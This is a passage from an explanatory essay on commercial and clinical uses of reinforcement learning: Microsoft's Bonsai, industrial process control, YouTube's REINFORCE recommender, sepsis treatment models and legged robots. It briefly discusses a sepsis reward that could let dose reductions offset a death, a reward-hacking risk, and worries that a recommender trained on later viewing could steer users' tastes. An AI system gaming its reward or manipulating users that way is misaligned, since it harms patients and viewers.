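Bonsai, the startup that had advised companies to try RL where they already used simulations, wanted to let a plant's own engineers do this work. Its founders, Keen Browne and Mark Hammond, had worked at Microsoft, which bought the company in June 2018 for an undisclosed sum (Nagel, 2018, *Microsoft Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Employees*). In 2020 Microsoft released a public preview of the product, by then called Project Bonsai.

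Gurdeep Pall, the Microsoft vice-president responsible, repeated to VentureBeat a joke among RL researchers that if you model your problem as an RL problem, "now you have two problems". The second includes choosing an algorithm and writing a reward. Bonsai addressed this with "machine teaching", in which somebody who knows the process, but not necessarily AI, breaks the task into skills that the software learns separately and then combines. A warehouse engineer might have a forklift learn first to line up with a pallet, then to drive towards it, and then to lift it. These shorter tasks are easier to learn, for the same reason that a reward every five steps made the 20-step task feasible.

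Customers described the skills in a programming language called Inkling. They stated the outcome they wanted, and the platform derived a reward function from it and selected an algorithm. The finished controller, which Microsoft called a "brain", could either advise operators or control the equipment directly. The teaching software was free, but Microsoft billed customers for the computing the simulations used and required a commercial licence for use on real equipment.

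Machine teaching still required a simulator. Microsoft said that a company needed one to use Bonsai, and that building one from scratch took a lot of expertise. A brain might need hundreds of thousands to millions of practice rounds, according to Microsoft's *AnyLogic and Project Bonsai help companies teach machines*, and no factory could offer that many on its production line. Customers could connect commercial simulation packages such as Simulink and AnyLogic, but someone still had to use them to model the particular process, check the model against the real equipment and correct it after a pilot.

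Bonsai therefore suited companies that already had a good simulator. The best-documented customer, the chemicals division of the Thai group SCG, had built its own. SCG was also the first customer to put a Bonsai system into production. Its Bonsai brain could run the simulation 100,000 times a day, helped by a faster approximation of the original model. Experienced engineers had taken several months to work out an efficient manufacturing sequence, and with Bonsai it took a week. Much of the benefit came from planning faster inside a simulator, which is less risky than letting a new controller run a reactor.

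Siemens used Bonsai to calibrate machine tools. Experts had needed 20 to 25 steps and more than two hours, while the brain reached a precision of two microns in four or five steps, taking 13 seconds. An unnamed company trained a brain to raise and lower bulldozer blades, and on several models it cut flatter ground than a PID controller did. Microsoft also reported that PepsiCo had developed a Bonsai system to adjust the machine that makes Cheetos.

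These results are plausible, but they come from Microsoft and its customers. None of the accounts gives the project's cost or describes a test as careful as the alternating-day test at the Trane sites. The results show that RL could do useful industrial work, but not how many companies would pay for it.

### Why Microsoft closed Bonsai

In February 2023 Microsoft laid off its Industrial Metaverse Core team, which it had formed about four months earlier. About 100 people lost their jobs, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (2023). The news site The Information reported that the team was called Project Bonsai internally (summarised in Mackie, *Microsoft Lays Off Core Metaverse Team*, 2023). Official support for the platform ended on 19 October (Binance, *Microsoft to shut down AI-based drone simulation software Airsim*, 2023). Pall had left the company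 the month before.

The closest thing to a documented reason comes from an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the February cuts, whom CoinDesk quoted and Mackie cited. This person said that Microsoft wanted to put projects with short-term revenue ahead of those that would take longer. Microsoft said only that it remained committed to the industrial metaverse and would concentrate on the areas that mattered most to customers. It was also cutting 10,000 jobs across the company, according to *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023).

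Several outlets blamed Microsoft's growing partnership with OpenAI. Greener (2023), in *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects*, noted that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had led both the Bonsai purchase and the OpenAI partnership, and inferred that the partnership had drawn attention away from Bonsai. OnMSFT's *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* (2023) made the same connection. Adminso's *Microsoft Cuts Off Industrial Metaverse Project ProjectAirsim* relayed secondhand an insider's remark that Scott was losing interest in the industrial projects as the partnership grew.

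Better evidence of the mood inside Microsoft comes from another team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes an executive telling staff that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing very hard for the use of OpenAI's newest models. The executive was not talking about Bonsai. The explanation is likely enough, but Microsoft never confirmed it.

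Microsoft did not publish Bonsai's sales either, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was losing money or merely growing too slowly. The anonymous source's explanation would fit a product that needed a long engineering project for each customer, but it would fit equally well if Bonsai was doing tolerably and OpenAI's models simply promised more. Microsoft kept AirSim, its drone simulator, when it laid off the Bonsai team, but in October 2023 Greener reported that AirSim would close too, on 15 December. Microsoft also scheduled another RL service, Azure AI Personalizer, for retirement on 1 October 2026. The retirements extended beyond RL, since MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services* lists two anomaly-detection services that were to go with Personalizer.

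### Industrial RL in 2025 and 2026

The clearest case of lasting paid use is at ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker in Japan. Neither PID nor advanced process control could run one of its distillation columns properly, so operators adjusted the settings by hand every 10 to 15 minutes. In January 2022 the automation company Yokogawa gave control of the column to an RL system for 35 days. The trial then continued for most of a year, and in March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. The system used 40% less steam than manual control, worked across a 40 °C range of outdoor temperatures and needed no retraining after a maintenance shutdown.

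The 40% is not comparable to Trane's 9% and 13%, because it was measured against people turning valves, not a tuned automatic controller. That probably also helps explain the sale. Where classical control works, RL has to recover its cost by saving a few per cent of energy, but here it also relieved overloaded operators of a tedious job.

The system was still running in December 2025, when Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan discussed it in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). Yokogawa's algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials, far fewer than Bonsai's brains, but Gopalakrishnan said a typical project takes one to two years. Most of that time evidently goes to engineering, testing and safety checks. He presented RL as an addition to PID and advanced process control, for the problems they cannot solve.

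In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several RL agents jointly control the removal of acid gas. *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* (Payne, 2025) reports that Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant to train the agents, then introduced them in three phases. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas, and about 5% less power. At a plant of that size, even the smaller saving may cover the cost of the simulator.

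Some of Bonsai's ideas also survived. Kence Anderson, who led the adoption of autonomous AI at Microsoft, now runs AMESA, which trains teams of industrial agents in simulators. In *I pioneered machine teaching at Microsoft* (2025), Anderson claims over 200 deployments across both companies and estimates that one nitrogen plant gained $1.2 million a year. In an interview, Pulse 2.0's *AMESA*, he puts the gain at an oil refinery at over $21 million a year, but also says that industrial AI pilots rarely reached production. AMESA, then called Composabl, announced in the press release *Driving Industrial AI Forward* that its platform for coordinating teams of agents was on sale through Microsoft's cloud marketplace. These figures come from a seller, but they suggest that vendors look for customers at sites where a small improvement is worth millions.

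Data centres are the other main market. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes RL models that make small changes to the airflow at Equinix, a company that runs data centres for others. Phaidra, Gao's company, combines RL with engineers' knowledge of cooling, according to *Semantic Blindness* (Singh and Levstik). It also sells operators an assistant that uses a language model. GeekWire reported that by March 2026 Phaidra had raised $120 million, had about 90 employees, and was testing and deploying a cooling system with the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Applied Digital. Phaidra's *News & announcements* page lists a partnership with Aligned Data Centers that September. The announcements do not show how much of this is regular paid use.

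When one of Phaidra's customers starts a large AI job, the chips heat up faster than a controller can respond if it waits for the temperature to rise, so operators run the cooling too hard all the time to be safe. Google did not emphasise this problem in 2018. Phaidra's agent monitors the power supply instead of the temperature and increases the cooling before the heat arrives. If that works reliably, the customer saves energy and can run more chips in the same building, which may be worth much more than the electricity saved.

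## Video recommendations and sepsis treatment

BCOOLER's engineers eventually ignored the old controller's records and trained on fresh data from the plants. YouTube and intensive-care units have far larger records of past decisions, and in 2018 two groups published RL systems that learned from them. One system recommended videos and went into daily use at YouTube. The other, the "AI Clinician", recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and remained a research project. Nobody had a realistic simulator of viewers or patients, so both groups relied on off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from records of another policy's decisions.

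### Rewarding the hours after a click

A supervised recommender predicts which video a user will click or watch next. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system that also counts what the user does afterwards. Its state is a neural network's summary of the user's history, and its action is to choose videos from a catalogue of millions. The system gives no reward for a video the user ignores, and it gives a clicked video credit for the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours.

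Suppose a user is equally likely to click on a celebrity clip and on the first lesson of a guitar course. The clip holds the user for 3 minutes, while the lesson leads to 40 minutes of guitar videos that evening. A system that predicts clicks would rank the two equally. If the reward were minutes watched, the RL system would credit the clip with 3 and the lesson with 40.

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, is one of the simplest in RL. For each recorded recommendation it changes the network's parameters in proportion to

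R × ∇log π(a|s)

where R is the total reward that followed and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the same recommendation more likely in the same situation. A recommendation followed by 40 minutes of viewing therefore gets a much larger push than one followed by 3.

### Importance weights

REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained made the choices in its training data. This was never quite true at YouTube, because new data arrived hours late and much of it came from other recommenders. A video that an older system showed constantly would collect a lot of reward for that reason alone.

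Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten imaginary items, whose rewards ranged from 1 point for item 1 to 10 points for item 10. The old policy favoured items with low rewards, choosing item 1 ten times in 55 and item 10 only once. Without a correction, the new policy ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its past frequency. It would therefore choose the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst, and would choose the mediocre items 5 and 6 most often.

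The remedy is to multiply each record by an importance weight:

w = π(a|s) / β(a|s)

β(a|s) is the probability that the old policy made this choice. If the old policy showed a video 1% of the time and the new one would show it 5% of the time, each record of that video gets a weight of 5. If the old policy showed it 20% of the time, the weight is 0.25. With these weights, the learner in the simulation found the best item.

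The team did not control many of YouTube's other recommenders and could not log their probabilities, so it trained another network to estimate those probabilities, β, from the recommenders' past choices. Very large weights could also let one lucky click on a rarely shown video distort the training, so the team capped the weights at about 20. When it tried a cap of about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

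They also had to allow for the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once. Ordinary REINFORCE keeps raising the probability of the single best video, even after that video is almost certain to appear. For a page filled by K random draws from the policy, Chen and colleagues multiplied each update by

K(1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, this factor is close to 16 for a video that the policy hardly ever picks. If the policy picks a video with a probability of 30%, the video already has a 99.7% chance of appearing somewhere on the page, and the factor is below 0.1. Training then stops promoting that video, which leaves room for others.

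The system still needed some data on videos it would not normally show. DeepMind's Atari player had explored by making random moves, but recommending videos at random could show users inappropriate ones. YouTube instead filled some places with the most probable videos and the rest with random picks from other likely candidates.

### The live tests

The team tested these changes one at a time on real users, over several days.

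| Change tested | Time spent watching | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploratory data from 5% of users | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Correction for showing many videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the percentages should not be added up, because the team tested each improvement against a system that already included the previous ones. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. In the next test, people watched slightly fewer videos for longer, and the team counted that as an improvement too. Both results may be good news, but neither measures how much people enjoyed the videos.

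In a 2019 talk, the lead author, Minmin Chen, called the system "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" (quoted in Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*). According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), Chen said it increased views across the site by nearly 1%. A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company was using RL but disputed that it was the most successful change in two years. The published tests can't resolve this dispute because they compare versions of REINFORCE with one another, not with the previous system.

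Even so, the Times estimated that a 1% gain could bring YouTube millions of extra hours of viewing a day and millions of dollars a year in advertising. A small video site, like a single building with its own BCOOLER, might never earn back what it paid its engineers.

The switch to REINFORCE, which Branwen presents as an agent replacing a tool, changed what the recommender was trained to maximise but left its autonomy about the same. The older recommender also chose what to show people without anyone approving each choice, and under both systems users decided what to click. The switch is therefore good evidence that RL can beat prediction as a way to train a recommender, but much weaker evidence that buyers prefer agents.

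### Contextual bandits

Many websites use a simpler relative of RL, the contextual bandit. The name comes from the problem of choosing which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play. A contextual bandit observes a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward for that action alone. It assumes that the choice does not affect later situations.

A news site might have two headlines for the same story. Given that a reader is on a phone in the morning, the bandit picks a headline and records whether the reader clicks. It has to try both headlines often enough to learn which works better for which readers, so it faces the same exploration problem as any RL system. But it doesn't have to work out which of the last 20 actions caused the result, and each record needs only one importance weight.

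Chen and colleagues mention successful uses of bandits in news recommendation and display advertising. The service Microsoft was offering its cloud customers in 2018 was also a contextual bandit. O'Reilly counted it as RL, but Irpan, who counted only deep RL, had no reason to include it. Many researchers treat bandits as a separate subject because bandits leave out the delayed consequences that make full RL both useful and difficult. If bandits count as RL, then RL was in regular commercial use well before 2018.

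Even full RL was easy to miss inside a large website. The YouTube model was one of many that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals before anyone saw them. Chen and colleagues also published their paper on the model ten months after Irpan's count. Facebook used RL to manage some of its notifications, where it replaced a supervised system and significantly increased user activity, according to Interconnects' *on the Horizon of applied RL*. Facebook retrained the policy every day on tens of millions of records and added a PID controller, the standard controller in cooling plants, to keep the policy's behaviour close to that of the old system.

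YouTube's REINFORCE recommender falls between a bandit and full RL. It adds up rewards over several hours, but its importance weight covers only the current recommendation. In principle, that weight should also be multiplied by a ratio for each later recommendation. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a newer recommender that multiplies the ratios over several steps. Chen and colleagues left the later ratios out of YouTube's system because the product can vary wildly, and accepted a small bias in return. They could take that risk because a live test would soon show whether the shortcut worked.

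### The AI Clinician

Sepsis treatment looks well suited to RL. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays too low, add drugs called vasopressors to raise it. They adjust the doses repeatedly over several days, and the most important outcome, whether the patient survives, comes much later. Over 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

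Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Its training data covered 17,083 patients in Boston intensive-care units between 2001 and 2012. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a paper on a later experiment with the system. For each block, the system recommended doses of fluid and noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor in septic shock.

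Returns ranged from −100 to +100 and reflected whether the patient was alive after 90 days. With only 750 states, the researchers didn't need a deep network. As Komorowski explains, they used policy iteration, a classical method that estimates the value of every dose in every state, switches to the best dose in each, and repeats until the choices stop changing.

The researchers concluded that the AI Clinician's choices were on average reliably better than the doctors'. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doses doctors gave matched the system's recommendations. *AI Clinician Can Aid Doctors in Treating Sepsis Patients* reported that the system equalled or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. But all of these results were estimates from the records of patients whom doctors had treated without the system's advice.

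### How ten decisions use up the records

Suppose that at each step a doctor is equally likely to choose treatment A or B, and the new policy always chooses A. If the doctor chose A, the importance weight for that step is 1/0.5 = 2. If the doctor chose B, the weight is 0, because the record no longer shows what would happen under the new policy. The weight for the whole stay is the product of the step weights. After ten steps, one record in 1,024 has a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of 0.

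On average the weight is still 1, so the method is correct in principle. But a set of 17,083 patients would shrink to about 17, and the estimated death rate would depend entirely on how those 17 happened to fare. Ten four-hour blocks last less than two days. The share of records that survive depends heavily on how often the doctors already do what the policy recommends:

| Decisions in a row | Doctors agree 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 95% of the time |
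|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.2% | 36% |

Researchers can therefore use records to reliably evaluate a policy that closely resembles existing practice, but a policy that would change medicine is much harder to evaluate this way because few doctors have ever followed it for long.

The finding about matching doses could also reflect how ill the patients were. Suppose that 800 patients are mildly ill and receive a low dose, and 10% of them die, while 200 are gravely ill and receive a high dose, and 50% of them die. A useless rule that recommends the low dose for everyone would match the treatment of the first 800. Mortality would be 10% where the doctors' doses matched the rule and 50% where they didn't, even though giving the low dose to the gravely ill might have killed more of them. Researchers can adjust for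 the signs of severity in the records, but not for those that doctors notice at the bedside and don't write down.

After other researchers had examined the work, the original team published a more detailed account, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The later experiment on prescribing used 24 patient scenarios, so it could show how the recommendations influenced doctors but not whether patients would benefit.

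### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a later study in the medical journal JAMA, addressed the narrower question of when to start vasopressin, a second drug that doctors may add when noradrenaline is not enough. Doctors don't agree on the timing. The researchers trained an RL model on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the model decided whether to start the drug. The researchers then tested the resulting rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

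The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, while the doctors gave it to 31%. It also tended to start the drug when the noradrenaline dose was lower. When the doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of death were 0.81 times as high as when they disagreed (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If following the rule caused this difference, it would lower a 40% death rate to about 35%.

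The study had advantages over the AI Clinician. It covered a single yes-or-no decision, used records from many more hospitals and included several checks on its conclusion. In one check, a crude rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock showed no benefit, which suggests that the model had learned more than simply to start the drug early.

Other checks were less reassuring. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks, gave every part of the reward equal weight, or reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. In the 628 California patients held back for testing, the estimated advantage in reward was 15 points, but the confidence interval ran from −48 to 129. The group was small, and an interval this wide is to be expected when few records closely follow the policy.

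Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, raised further objections. The data left out important influences on survival, such as whether the patient had received the right antibiotics. The reward gave −20 for a death and +1 for each reduction in the noradrenaline dose, so (ignoring discounting) twenty reductions could offset a death. This was another case of reward shaping, which risks reward hacking. Murray and colleagues also thought the simple rules in the main comparison started vasopressin too late for a fair test. Randomised trials of drugs of this type had found at most a small effect on mortality, with a relative risk of 0.95 and an interval that included 1 (no benefit).

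The intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that the study did not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues called for randomised trials before anyone used the rule at the bedside. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers planned to introduce the model in real clinical settings.

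No trial of the rule, or of the AI Clinician, seems to have reported results in patients. Two trials address the underlying question of when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that compares starting it at a low and at a high dose of other vasopressors. Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists a trial with 300 patients, in which an alert prompts the doctor either early or at the standard stage. Both trials use fixed thresholds that people chose. If patients do better with early treatment, that will support the RL rule's general preference for starting earlier, but it won't show that the rule's hour-by-hour advice adds any benefit.

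### Experiments on viewers and on patients

Hospitals experiment on patients, but slowly and with a few options that doctors already consider reasonable. A simple randomised trial would need about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%, and each outcome would take weeks to observe. YouTube, with its two billion monthly users, could detect a change of 0.07% in viewing time within days and could withdraw a bad version immediately.

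YouTube could let its system try unfamiliar videos on 5% of its users because a dull recommendation wastes only a few seconds. A hospital could not give random doses to 5% of its patients, because a bad dose can kill. Medical ethics and regulation reflect this difference. Kalimouttou and colleagues could study old records without asking each patient for consent, but a trial of their rule would need approval from an ethics board, a plan for stopping early and probably a fixed version of the software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates some treatment-recommendation software as a medical device. A policy that was retrained every day, as YouTube's was, would be hard to test and regulate in this way, because the version that passed the trial would soon be out of date.

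Hospitals have been more willing to use software that only warns of sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes one such system, TREWS, which researchers studied across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours than when they left the alerts unaddressed. Clinicians who respond quickly may differ in other ways, so the software may not account for the whole gap. A widely used alert from the records company Epic detected only 33% of sepsis cases in independent tests, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

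The AI Clinician only recommended doses, so it was a tool too, and this was not a victory for tools over agents. A doctor responds to an alert by looking at the patient again, but following a recommended dose means departing from normal practice based on a calculation that nobody has tested at the bedside. The missing evidence was a more serious obstacle than any preference for human control. Like YouTube, companies that sell coding assistants would later have a constant supply of users to learn from.

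### What longer viewing may cost

YouTube's tests could measure viewing time within days, but they were not designed to measure whether viewers were better off a year later. Research by Jonas Kaiser and Yasodara Córdova concluded that YouTube's efforts to keep people watching pushed them towards extremist content (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). The Times told the story of Caleb Cain, a young man who spent years absorbed in far-right videos, many of which YouTube had recommended, before he rejected the far right.

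With RL, the worry is that a system could be trained to change people's tastes. Chen said in the 2019 talk that the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. Unlike a system that predicts the next click, one trained with a reward for later viewing earns more reward if today's video makes the person want more of the same tonight. REINFORCE counted rewards for at most ten hours, which limits how far ahead it could be trained to steer anyone, although small shifts might accumulate over many evenings.

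Company officials denied that the algorithm led users to more extreme material. They told the Times that in internal tests, viewers of an extreme video received more moderate recommendations on average, but they declined to share the data. The spokesman said RL was meant to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias towards popular videos. The published tests support at least part of this, since the importance weights nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos. That change could lead viewers to harmless material, such as guitar lessons, or to extreme material, such as conspiracy theories.

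The outside evidence is mixed. Tomkins quotes a study by Ribeiro and colleagues that found that users "consistently migrate from milder to more extreme content". *YouTube Algorithms Don't Turn Unsuspecting Masses Into Extremists, New Study Suggests* (Wolfe, 2022) reports on later research that cast doubt on the most prominent theories that YouTube's recommendations radicalise users. Cain's case is also weak evidence about RL itself. YouTube had begun to favour viewing time over clicks in 2012, and Cain's move to the far right was complete by November 2016, apparently before YouTube was using REINFORCE.

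In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta had been a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. YouTube, which had argued at trial that it was not a social media platform, appealed in July. The woman's lawyers had concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, so the verdict concerned the pursuit of viewing time, not the use of RL to increase it.

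## Robots that walk and handle objects

Robots are much easier to simulate than viewers or patients, and a simulated robot can fall over a million times without damage, so walking machines looked like an obvious use for RL. But Boston Dynamics' research papers described classical techniques such as convex optimisation, which calculate good movements from equations for the robot's body. Irpan had nevertheless met people who assumed that the company, whose robots run and do backflips in popular videos, must be using RL.

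### Planning with a model of the physics

Boston Dynamics used model predictive control for both its four-legged robot, Spot, and its humanoid, Atlas. While the robot moves, the controller repeatedly chooses the next H actions to minimise

c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_H, a_H), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here f is the engineers' model of the physics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The cost c might be high when the robot leans too far or strains a motor. The robot carries out the first action, measures the result and solves the problem again. With RL, most of the computation happens during training, and the policy needs very little while the robot is running.

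Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* explains how the older method got Atlas through an obstacle course. Engineers designed moves such as vaults and backflips on a computer and stored them in a library. Atlas detected boxes and gaps with a depth camera and picked the stored moves that fitted best. The controller then adjusted the force, posture and timing, so engineers did not need to design separate moves for jumping off a 40 cm platform and a 52 cm one. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* describes a demonstration in which Atlas carried a tool bag. Engineers included the bag in the controller's calculations because its weight affects the whole robot's momentum.

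This worked because the engineers knew the robot's dimensions and weight, and the obstacles were rigid. They needed no training data, and they could inspect a plan to find out why the robot fell. But Atlas could only do moves that resembled something in the library. It could not go from a fast jog into a backflip, and it stopped if somebody moved a box too far from its place on the map.

Spot had to walk on less predictable ground. In one customer's building, it has to step over the edge of a container for liquids, on a floor that may be wet or greasy. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that Spot's controller dealt with such places by calculating dozens of plans at once, each with a different pattern of steps, and using the one with the best score. This took less than a millisecond. RL had to improve on a controller that already let the robots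 go hundreds of hours between falls.

### From simulation to mud

A policy that walks well in a simulator may fall over on a real robot, whose motors respond late and whose feet slip. The commonest remedy is domain randomisation, in which each simulated robot practises under slightly different physics. Training then maximises

E[J(π, φ)]

where J(π, φ) is the expected total reward of policy π under physical conditions φ, such as the friction of the floor, and E averages over the conditions. Suppose that policy A scores 100 when the friction is exactly 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while policy B scores 80 at every value from 0.5 to 1.25. Training at 0.8 alone would favour A. Randomised training would favour B, which is the only one of any use on a floor that nobody has measured. B's 20 missing points are the price, since a policy that has to cope with everything tends to be less precise.

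Randomisation was not enough for rough ground. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020). When they applied RL directly, the policy got too little useful feedback and did not learn to walk in a reasonable time. They therefore first trained a "teacher" policy that received the exact shape of the ground and the robot's contact with it, which only a simulator can supply. They then trained a "student" policy to imitate the teacher using only the joint and motion sensors that the real robot has. The software also made the terrain harder as the policy improved, so the policy kept earning rewards.

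The team compared the result with a leading model-based controller on the same kind of robot:

| Test | Learned controller | Model-based controller |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on moss | 0.45 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Speed in mud | 0.34 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Speed in vegetation | 0.25 m/s | Failed |
| Highest step climbed with an unfamiliar 10 kg load | 13.4 cm | None |

The speeds make the model-based controller look better than it was, because they leave out its falls, after which a person had to set the robot upright. The learned controller also replaced a model-based one in an underground search contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. It controlled two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

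Lee and colleagues' robot crossed mud and snow, although its simulator contained only rigid ground and no plants. Apparently, a policy that has learned to recover from many kinds of slip and stumble can do so even when its training didn't include the particular cause. Lee and colleagues note that one could previously have argued that simulators were too crude to prepare a robot for the real world, and that this was a fundamental limit on the method.

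Training was still slow, with earlier policies for rough ground taking between 12 and 120 hours. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from ETH Zurich and the chip company Nvidia ran both the simulation and the training on a single graphics processor, with thousands of simulated robots practising at once. ANYmal learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground, including stairs, in under twenty. If 4,000 robots each walk for half a second per update, a run of 1,500 updates contains about 35 days of experience.

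The speed mattered mainly because engineers have to tune rewards by trial and error, which Irpan found frustrating. Rudin and colleagues used nine reward terms, including one for longer strides, which look better. An engineer can test only one version of the rewards every five days if each run takes 120 hours, but 24 versions in an eight-hour day if each run takes 20 minutes.

Policies that do well in simulation can still fail on real robots. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies for the Go2, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. Only one of them had to save energy. The other mastered harder terrain in simulation, but on the real robot it failed all five attempts at a course with 10 cm and 20 cm steps and a ramp. When the researchers added a 20-millisecond delay to the simulator, the energy-saving policy's speed errors rose by only about a third, while the other policy's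 nearly tripled. The other policy's better score in simulation had depended partly on instant responses.

### Spot's new controller

Boston Dynamics added RL to Spot's walking software in March 2024. The earlier software calculated dozens of plans at once, which used a lot of the robot's computing power. The rule that chose among the plans was also hard to change, because a change that prevented one kind of fall could cause another. A learned policy now handles the part of the strategy that engineers had found hard to program. A model-based controller still does the part it already did well, but it no longer has to compare so many plans.

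The company trained the policy in over a million simulations with random stairs, surfaces and friction. The reward depended on following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. Engineers then tried the policy on a fleet of test robots that together walk for more than 2,000 hours a week. When a robot fell, they recreated the fall in the simulator where possible and added it to the training or the tests. BCOOLER's team had no comparable test setup, because it could not build a spare cooling plant and risk damaging it.

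Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, both in its own fleet and at customers' sites, even on very slippery surfaces. It gives no new figure to compare with the earlier "hundreds of hours", so the size of the improvement is unknown. Spot was already reliable, so the improvement on ordinary floors may have been modest.

The best published figure for Spot is for speed, and it comes from a research version. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained a policy that ran at 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of the standard controller. They call the policy "end-to-end", but a simple hand-written formula still sits between it and the motors. Fifty times a second the policy outputs a number a for each joint, and the formula turns it into a torque in newton-metres:

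τ = 60(0.2a + q₀ − q) − 1.5v

Here q₀ is the joint's default angle, q its current angle and v its speed. If a is 1 and the joint is at rest in its default position, the torque is 12. If the joint is already turning at 2 radians per second in the direction of the torque, the torque falls to 9. The formula uses the proportional and derivative terms of the PID controller that runs valves in a chemical plant.

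Miller and colleagues also improved the simulator, because the real motors had produced less torque than expected in their first attempts. They gave the same commands to the real and the simulated Spot and compared the two sets of joint readings. One of their measures was the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the readings in one set would have to move to match the other. A search program tried about 1,000 combinations of eight simulator settings for friction and motor limits to bring the two sets closer, and one round of this was enough to train a good policy.

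Boston Dynamics thus adopted RL within a few years of researchers solving its two main technical problems, slow training and poor transfer. Irpan's 2018 observation about the company was correct, but it described the state of RL at the time. The company has not said why it waited until 2024. It may have been in no hurry because its classical controller worked so well.

The change is weaker evidence of what buyers want. Boston Dynamics' *Electric New Era for Atlas* reported over 1,500 Spot deployments in April 2024, weeks after the RL update, so the robot had sold well without RL. Spot already walked its inspection routes without anyone approving each step, which made it an agent under either controller. Existing customers received the learned policy in a software update and never had to choose between the two controllers. Buyers accepted the agent first, and Boston Dynamics later decided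 that RL was a better way to build it.

RL made more difference to ANYbotics, the company that sells ANYmal. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum*, the company's first inspection robot, launched in 2019, did not meet the performance requirements and walked less well than robots from competitors such as Boston Dynamics. ANYbotics adopted ETH Zurich's RL software in 2020 and, according to the article, soon led the field. The company's own *Superior Robot Mobility* also credits RL with much more robust walking than optimisation had achieved. Both accounts rely on information from the company, but the ETH Zurich field tests support them. ANYbotics lacked Boston Dynamics' long experience of classical control, so it had more to gain from a method that partly replaced that experience.

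### Why handling objects is harder

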